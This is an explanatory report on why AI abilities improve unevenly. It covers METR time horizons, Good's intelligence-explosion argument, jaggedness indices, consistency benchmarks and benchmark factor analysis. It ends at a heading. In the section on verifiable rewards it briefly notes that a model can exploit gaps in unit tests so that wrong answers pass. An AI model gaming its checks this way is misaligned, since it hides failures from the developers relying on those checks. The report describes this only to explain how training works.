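# Uneven AI progress and the capabilities that speed up AI research

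## How AI systems improve, and three questions about uneven progress

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved much faster than others, and the same system can surpass experts at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Two months later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work from the research organisation Epoch AI. The six included a successor to GPT-6 Astra, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

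This pattern matters more for AI than for other tools because AI can partly do the job of building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The leading companies already use their own best models for that work, so which abilities improve first may affect how soon the next systems arrive.

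### Models, training and compute

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little so that the program's outputs come closer to what its developers want. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a job in many steps.

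Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a well-known benchmark called SWE-bench. The model receives the code of a real open-source project and a bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates a good model from a better one.

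Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model is given an enormous amount of text and predicts, at each point, what comes next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Good predictions across everything people write require knowledge of grammar, facts and programming languages, as well as a fair amount of reasoning, so pretraining produces some competence in many fields at once. But the model learns only to continue text as its human authors would have.

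In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The source of the score therefore matters a great deal. A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that verifiable rewards are used because, for many tasks, it is hard to demonstrate the right path but easy to check the answer.

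Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts customer records. The model produces sixteen versions. A computer runs each against a set of unit tests, short programs that compare the function's output with the correct one, and five versions pass. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make code like those five more likely and code like the other eleven less likely, and moves on to another problem. No programmer has shown the model a solution, and it may arrive at methods that no programmer would have used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of work that allow such checks, including mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games that can be won or lost. The form of training it describes also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The guide points out that a model can still find wrong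 answers that pass the check, for example by exploiting a gap in the tests.

Plenty of valuable work, such as giving wise advice, can't be checked by a program. Developers can instead have a judge, often another model, grade each response against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these rewards semi-verifiable. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of these verdicts, so the judge's errors affect the score. Some work, such as choosing a new research direction, is hard to score even this way because nobody knows for months whether it went well.

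All of this takes compute, the computing work that chips perform, which companies measure in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money. They use it in three ways. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a finished model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs, usually smaller, that help researchers plan the main run. For example, they might train two small models that differ in one design choice and see which performs better. Inference compute goes into running a finished model, and every answer uses more of it. An agent that does AI research uses both inference and experimental compute, because the company has to run the agent and the experiments it proposes. A company could therefore have as many of these agents as it wanted and still have to wait for chips.

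### The time horizon

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, which limits its use for tracking models that keep improving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

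A review of that paper on the blog emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations onto a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

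For most tasks METR gets the human time by paying professionals to attempt the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the model's horizon, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The average hides a good deal of variety. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, that model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

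The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

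These figures need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Long tasks are also scarce and expensive to time. METR's January revision of the measure, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates.

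The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and the person in the comparison is roughly comparable to a new hire who has never seen the project. A one-week horizon in software therefore does not imply a one-week horizon in other fields. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizon lengths were very different.

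### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who talk about uneven progress may be making any of three claims. The first, unevenness, is that a system's abilities differ in level or improve at different speeds. The second, transfer, is that training in one domain improves performance in another. The third, acceleration, is that some abilities make the next generation of AI arrive sooner. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

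Imagine a company whose model is better than any engineer at writing the low-level code that chips run during training, but worse than a law student at translating contracts. The company trains the two abilities separately, and training one does not improve the other. Its training code already runs as fast as its chips allow, so better coding cannot speed up work on the next model. In this example, the abilities are uneven, but there is no transfer or acceleration.

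Transfer can occur without unevenness or acceleration. In another version of the example, the model is as good at coding as at translation, relative to people. The company trains it only on code, but each coding exercise improves its translation as much as its coding. The training code still has no inefficiencies to remove, so the model can't speed up progress by improving it.

To isolate acceleration, suppose the company again trains the two abilities separately and keeps them level, but its training code is slow. Each gain in coding now helps speed up that code, so training runs become cheaper and the successor model arrives months earlier. The successor may well also translate better, because the company can spend the savings on translation practice. Someone who compared only the two models' scores would see coding and translation rise together and might attribute this to transfer, even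 though coding practice never directly improved translation.

The claims also need different evidence. To show unevenness, researchers compare a system with people across many tasks. To show transfer, they train a model in one domain, test it in another, and compare it with a model that did not have the extra training. To show acceleration, they need to measure how much time or compute an ability saves in building the next system, which test scores alone cannot show.

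Reports of new results tend to touch on all three questions in a few lines. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, and that models did worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is good evidence of unevenness, but it does not show whether training in code transfers to other work, because the models might have done even worse without it. The article treats whether gains on checkable work carry over to other work as the central unanswered question. The effect on acceleration is also unclear, because designing evaluations and writing code are both part of AI research, and a list of what models do well and badly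 does not show which of the two is delaying the next model.

### Good's argument for a feedback loop

The idea that AI could speed up its own development is older than any of these systems. The statistician I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing, gave it its classic form in 1965. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes only a few sentences, and its steps are these:

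1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

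The inference to "even better machines" depends on a further premise, that people designed the ultraintelligent machine. As a better designer than any person, that machine can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it should therefore be able to design a machine better than itself. That is plausible if people were limited by design skill, but less so if they built the ultraintelligent machine mainly by using more chips than anyone before.

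Good only implies the repetition in step 4. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it explicitly as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third. He calls this process recursive self-improvement, and he also uses the term for modest versions, including those in which people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Good's premises allow for gains that fizzle out, because they do not specify how large each improvement is or how long each round takes, and an explosion depends on both.

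Good's argument starts from a machine defined as better than people at every intellectual activity, but actual systems have surpassed people at some activities first. Good himself remarked that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

He assumed more than he needed to. The argument relies on the machine's superiority only when it designs other machines, so it would still hold for a system that was better than every engineer at building AI but very bad at law, poetry and medicine.

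"The design of machines" also involves several activities. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into tasks typical of scientists, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve compute, and tasks typical of engineers, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment. Current models are better at some of these tasks than others. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of four times. But Anthropic also reports that Claude is far behind people at choosing goals.

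Good's third step does not follow as he wrote it for a system that surpasses people at only part of the design work, because people still do the rest and every turn of the loop depends on them. Toner and colleagues write that some observers see today's use of AI as the early stages of the loop Good described, while others compare it to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. They add that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

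## What jaggedness means and how to measure it

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks, compared with the usual pattern of human abilities. A pocket calculator divides better than any person and can do almost nothing else, but this puzzles nobody because nobody expects more of it. Today's models do so many kinds of work that people expect their abilities to go together as a person's do. For example, a person who can prove a new theorem can normally also count the mugs in a photograph.

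### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals evolved the ability to see and move over a very long time, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard to people only because they have not yet mastered it. The general claim that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

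*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need to sample tasks and measure how hard each one is for people and for AI. But researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and they tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If they look only at the remaining tasks, they will find that the ones that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa, even if there is no such pattern across all tasks. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012.

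The word "jagged" comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in September 2023. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts the experiment, in which 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic assignments. Some worked without AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in up to 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 32% higher on average.

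The other half had to tell a company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in a set of interview notes. Consultants without AI chose the right brand about 84% of the time. The figure was 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders who did not know the right answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive.

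In the experiment, skilled people doing familiar work could not reliably tell where GPT-4's competence ended, a boundary the experimenters called the jagged frontier. They had designed the brand assignment so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without human guidance, which means the result can't show how common such tasks are.

### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in January 2026, proposes a way to quantify jaggedness. The method starts from a list of abilities, and the paper discusses several ways to choose them. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, can be short, because established theories of human cognition have only ten to twenty main categories. But it may omit skills that people lack, and it is unclear how well scores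 on such tests predict practical performance. Practical skills, such as writing and coding, mean more to users, but one European classification contains about 14,000 of them. A list could also follow the tasks for which people actually use AI. This would be useful to policymakers, but it would keep changing and always lag behind actual use.

The next choice is a human baseline, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Morris and colleagues use the average of a group because individual people are uneven too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match those of the group counts as smooth.

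The researchers then convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person in the baseline group. Some z-scores could be enormous, so Morris and colleagues clip them to the range from −C to C. With C = 3, a z-score of 12 becomes 3 and a z-score of −5 becomes −3.

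The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's own clipped z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i and z̄ is the mean of the clipped z-scores. J runs from 0, when all the z-scores are equal, up to C.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. The mathematics test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question competition. The visual test, ARC-AGI-1, has puzzles where the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

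| | Mathematics score | Mathematics z | Visual score | Visual z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 6.24 (σ = 3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (σ = 22.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the visual z-score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. Each is about 1.50 from their mean of 0.49, so J is 1.50. The newer model improved on both tests, but much more on the visual one, so its z-scores are closer together and J falls to 0.91. Morris and colleagues suggest using changes in J to study training, for example to see whether verifiable rewards make models more jagged.

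### What can distort the index

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. J also depends on which tasks are chosen. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took four mathematics tests instead of one and had a z-score of 1.99 on each, J would drop from 1.50 to 1.20, even though the model had not changed.

A test with a maximum score can make a model look smoother than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 13 of 15 points in mathematics, so its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, could not score much higher. Even a perfect score would have given Gemini 3 Pro a z-score of only 2.50, and J would still have fallen, to about 1.01. If the newer model's mathematical ability had grown far more than its visual ability, these tests could not have shown it.

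Open-ended tests avoid this ceiling. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked somewhat older models 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and kept requesting new ideas until the model repeated itself or stopped making sense. The weaker models had few ideas on any question, while the stronger ones had many on some questions and very few on others. Some of this wider spread is expected, because a count can't go below zero and so has more room to vary when the average is high. The study has no human scores, so it can't be used to calculate J.

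The human baseline matters as much as the tests. In the Gemini example, the mathematics baseline comes from people who took a selective competition, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the visual baseline comes from ordinary people. If ordinary adults had also supplied the mathematics baseline, most would have done very badly, and both models would probably have reached the limit of 3. J would then have been about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still look smoother, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

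It is also hard to say what counts as a high J. A person who is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and one below in visual reasoning has a J of 1, which is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. To call a model unusually jagged, researchers would need to know how much J varies among individual people.

J also doesn't measure how good a system is. A system exactly two standard deviations above the human average on every task has a J of zero, because no task differs from its mean z-score of 2. A system two standard deviations below average on every task also has a J of zero. Clipping can give even a very uneven system the same score. If a model is four standard deviations above the human average at translation and forty above it at coding, both z-scores are clipped to 3 and J is again zero. A falling J could therefore mean that a model's weaknesses are disappearing, or that more of its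 abilities have passed the clipping limit.

One remedy is to report the whole profile instead of a single number. A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does this to judge how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition. For each one, it would report the percentage of a representative sample of adults, all with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, that the system outperforms. Because the list and the baseline are fixed, results from different models would be comparable. But percentages have a ceiling too, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties, including attention and learning, still lack good tests.

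### Unreliability on near-identical tasks

An average score can also hide unevenness within a domain. Two models might each get 90% on an arithmetic test. One fails every fraction problem and no others. The other fails one problem in ten, with no pattern a user can see. Their z-scores are identical, but a user can avoid giving the first model fractions and has to check every answer from the second.

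The economist Joshua Gans uses "jagged" mainly for this second problem. In the mathematical model of Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks are points on a line and similar tasks lie close together. The AI knows the right answer at some scattered points and has to interpolate between them. If it knows the answers at a and b, its expected squared error on a task at x between them is

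(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them. A slight change to a request can therefore move the user from a point where the AI is reliable to one where its answer is a guess.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the bridge alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points lie at random with an average density of λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, so the user's expected error is 1/(3λ), twice the figure calculated from the average gap.

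In this model, a larger AI system has more pylons. Doubling their number shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but 80% of the walker's route is still on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. The explanation depends on new knowledge arriving in the same random pattern as the old. A developer who found the longest spans and added pylons there first would make the bridge both safer and more even.

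Users also benefit if they can see where the pylons are. Someone who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres should avoid the original bridge if its spans all look alike, because the average gap they would experience is 6.8 metres. If they can tell the spans apart, they can use the short ones. This fits the consultants' difficulty with GPT-4, which was useful for much of their work, though they had little indication of when to stop relying on it.

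Gans's model is theoretical. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, is the best source of measurements of how current models behave on near-identical tasks. Its questions are easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same reasoning.

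Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on every prompt six times, without tools. They calculated the chance that a model gets a prompt right on a single try, and the chance that it gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries. On the 16-answer measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on the 16-answer measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

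Any test this strict will lower scores, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the drop. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It passed 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

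Failing one prompt only weakly predicted that a model would fail the others in the same family. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Gans's model describes such sudden gaps between neighbouring tasks. But the gaps are often in the same place for models from different companies, so chance differences in what each model has learned can't fully explain them.

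Weakness in vision also accounts for much of the unreliability. Misperceived images caused 73% of the wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company produced a figure of 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include an image. But more reasoning also helped little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, but only from 67% to 70% on vision prompts.

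The exam does not show that people are more reliable than models. Four people tried each original prompt, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the prompts that at least three of them solved. Even on those, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. Each person had only one attempt and saw none of the variants, so the exam did not measure human consistency.

People and models found different things hard. Before the final selection of prompts, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, at 76%. Models did best on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox but isn't the missing test of it, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that seemed easy for people and that at least one model had failed, which leaves out most of the tasks a fair sample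 would include. Their choice did not guarantee that the newest models would fail, though, because 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the prompts were finished.

### Why compare AI with people at all?

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", which suggests an objection. If a language model were the baseline, people would be jagged, because they can recognise a friend across a crowded street but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. On this view, J measures only how far a model is from human beings. Changing the baseline changes J without changing the model, so J is a poor guide to how the model works or what it will learn next.

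That seems right, but the differences between a model's abilities and people's still have practical consequences, because people designed most jobs for other people. An accountant who understands tax law can also read a smudged receipt, so firms give both tasks to the same person without testing whether they can read receipts. A model that answers tax-law questions better than any accountant but misreads one receipt in fifty can't take over the job unless someone checks the receipts or the firm reorganises the work.

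Many safeguards depend on the same expectation. A professional examination, for example, tests the difficult parts of a job and assumes that candidates can do the easy parts, which is reasonable for humans. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model excel at something hard may overestimate its competence elsewhere. They are unsure whether jaggedness makes AI more dangerous overall. A model with great technical skill and little common sense could cause accidents, but its weaknesses might keep it dependent on human help.

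This reply has a limit, because firms can redesign jobs around what AI does well. The relevant comparison is then between a model's abilities and the demands of the work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring an AI agent's abilities, weighting each by its importance to a particular task, and seeing where the agent falls short. J has no such weights, so a weakness that never comes up at work raises J as much as one that comes up every hour. A model that miscounts mugs may still write excellent training code. Morris and colleagues recommend looking specifically at the skills used in AI research when forecasting how fast AI will improve.

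## Whether different abilities improve together

An AI system that is worse at one task than at another can also be improving more slowly at the weaker task. If the two abilities improve at the same speed, the weaker one reaches each level of performance a fixed time after the stronger one, but if the weaker one improves more slowly, it falls further behind every year. One model's scores show only the gap at one point in time, so researchers need measurements from several years to tell whether the two abilities are improving at the same speed.

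### Time horizons outside software

METR's first time horizons came from software and research tasks. METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, used nine existing benchmarks to look for the same trend in other fields. Each benchmark had published scores for many models and an estimate, sometimes very rough, of how long people need for the tasks. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself answering the questions.

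The researchers fitted the same kind of curve as before, with an allowance for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The new term, c, is the success rate from guessing alone, which is 25% on a question with four options. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, the researchers could estimate both the horizon h and the steepness β. They often had only one overall percentage, so they assumed the curve was as steep as on METR's own tasks, where each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

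Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40. With that steepness and no guessing, a model with a 20-minute horizon should succeed on about 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, for an overall score of 50%. METR worked backward from the overall score to the horizon that would produce it. The method can be badly wrong when a model's horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks.

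In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On benchmarks where agents operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Poor tools may explain some of that gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also had very short horizons on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying code.

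Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. Its horizon, which METR calculated by a different method, was doubling about every 20 months.

The measure made no sense for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those figures would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, because o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

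### Lags and growing gaps

Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and two minutes in computer use, and both double every four months. Computer use needs log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings to reach 100 minutes, which takes about 23 months. The 50-fold gap is therefore a lag of about two years. METR also described computer use in 2025 as about two years behind. After those 23 months, the ratio is still 50 to 1 because the mathematics horizon has grown at the same rate, but the model has a horizon of at least 100 minutes in both.

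A difference in speed has a much larger effect. The table compares four-month doublings with the rate METR found for self-driving, with both starting from the same horizon.

| Years | Growth with four-month doublings | Growth with 0.6 doublings a year | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 1.5-fold | 5 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 2.3-fold | 28 |
| 3 | 512-fold | 3.5-fold | 147 |

At 0.6 doublings a year, 512-fold growth would take 15 years.

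METR's study included few abilities with short horizons, so it can't show whether weak abilities usually catch up, keep pace or stall. That matters because, as METR points out, how soon AI can do all of a kind of work depends on how fast it acquires the last skills required. The study also left out most of the work done by managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

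### Where the trends stand now

METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time of time horizons in software at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, even though the two sets overlapped heavily. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for November 2026, but this figure comes from a newer set of tasks, so it is not evidence that progress has slowed from 89 days.

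The horizon of any one model is less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

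The growth rate is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler would need more data from METR to test this.

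Other fields have no comparable series. In mathematics and science, the best models get nearly full marks on many of the tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, METR found in 2025 that the best models did about as well on questions that take people a long time as on quicker ones, so it could not estimate their horizons reliably. For computer use and driving, METR's main time-horizon page still refers readers to the 2025 study. If those abilities kept improving at their 2025 rates, a two-minute horizon in computer use in March 2025 would have grown 32-fold by November 2026, to about an hour. The self-driving horizon would have doubled once over the same period, but both figures are extrapolations rather than measurements.

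Even within software and research, AI may do better on benchmark tasks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two estimates of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. One was a METR-style horizon inferred from benchmark scores, and the other came from figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their own companies. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

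If a 33-fold gap stayed constant while horizons doubled every 3.6 months, it would amount to a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend, which would mean the two horizons also grow at different rates. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish whether they do.

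### A general factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can also compare models' scores across benchmarks to study whether abilities improve together, which doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI measured how similarly each pair of 15 benchmarks ranked models. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

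Principal component analysis is the standard tool for summarising many correlations. It treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. If every score rose and fell together, the points would lie along a line. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores and accounts for a share of their variance, a measure of their total spread. When the first component accounts for a large share and gives every benchmark a positive weight, it is a general capability factor.

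If K benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how closely they correlate. Two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 give a share of 90%. Five uncorrelated benchmarks give 20%, because each component explains an equal fifth of the variance. A share of 90% on five benchmarks needs an average correlation of about 0.88, while a share of 50% on thirty benchmarks needs about 0.48.

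Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to models with scores on at least eight recent benchmarks. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The analysis filled in the many missing scores using those of the most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

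The second component was much smaller, and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weights to benchmarks where an agent works through a job in many steps, and negative weights to some vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A colleague of the researcher identified this pattern with Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

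Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. It accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of the 19 AI models Krakauer analyzed on five benchmarks.

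Krakauer also grouped models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. This would fit with companies first improving everything by making models larger and then beginning to specialise. However, the later group contains only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

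When Krakauer removed the general factor from the scores, the remaining correlations between benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Most of this comes from the arithmetic of removing the factor, so it is weak evidence that models trade one ability for another. Removing a factor that weights five tests about equally leaves each model with scores that must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation towards −0.25. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still had a correlation of +0.59, and simple arithmetic problems and short coding exercises had a correlation of +0.53. There may therefore be smaller groups of related abilities under the general factor, as there are in people.

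### The Epoch Capabilities Index

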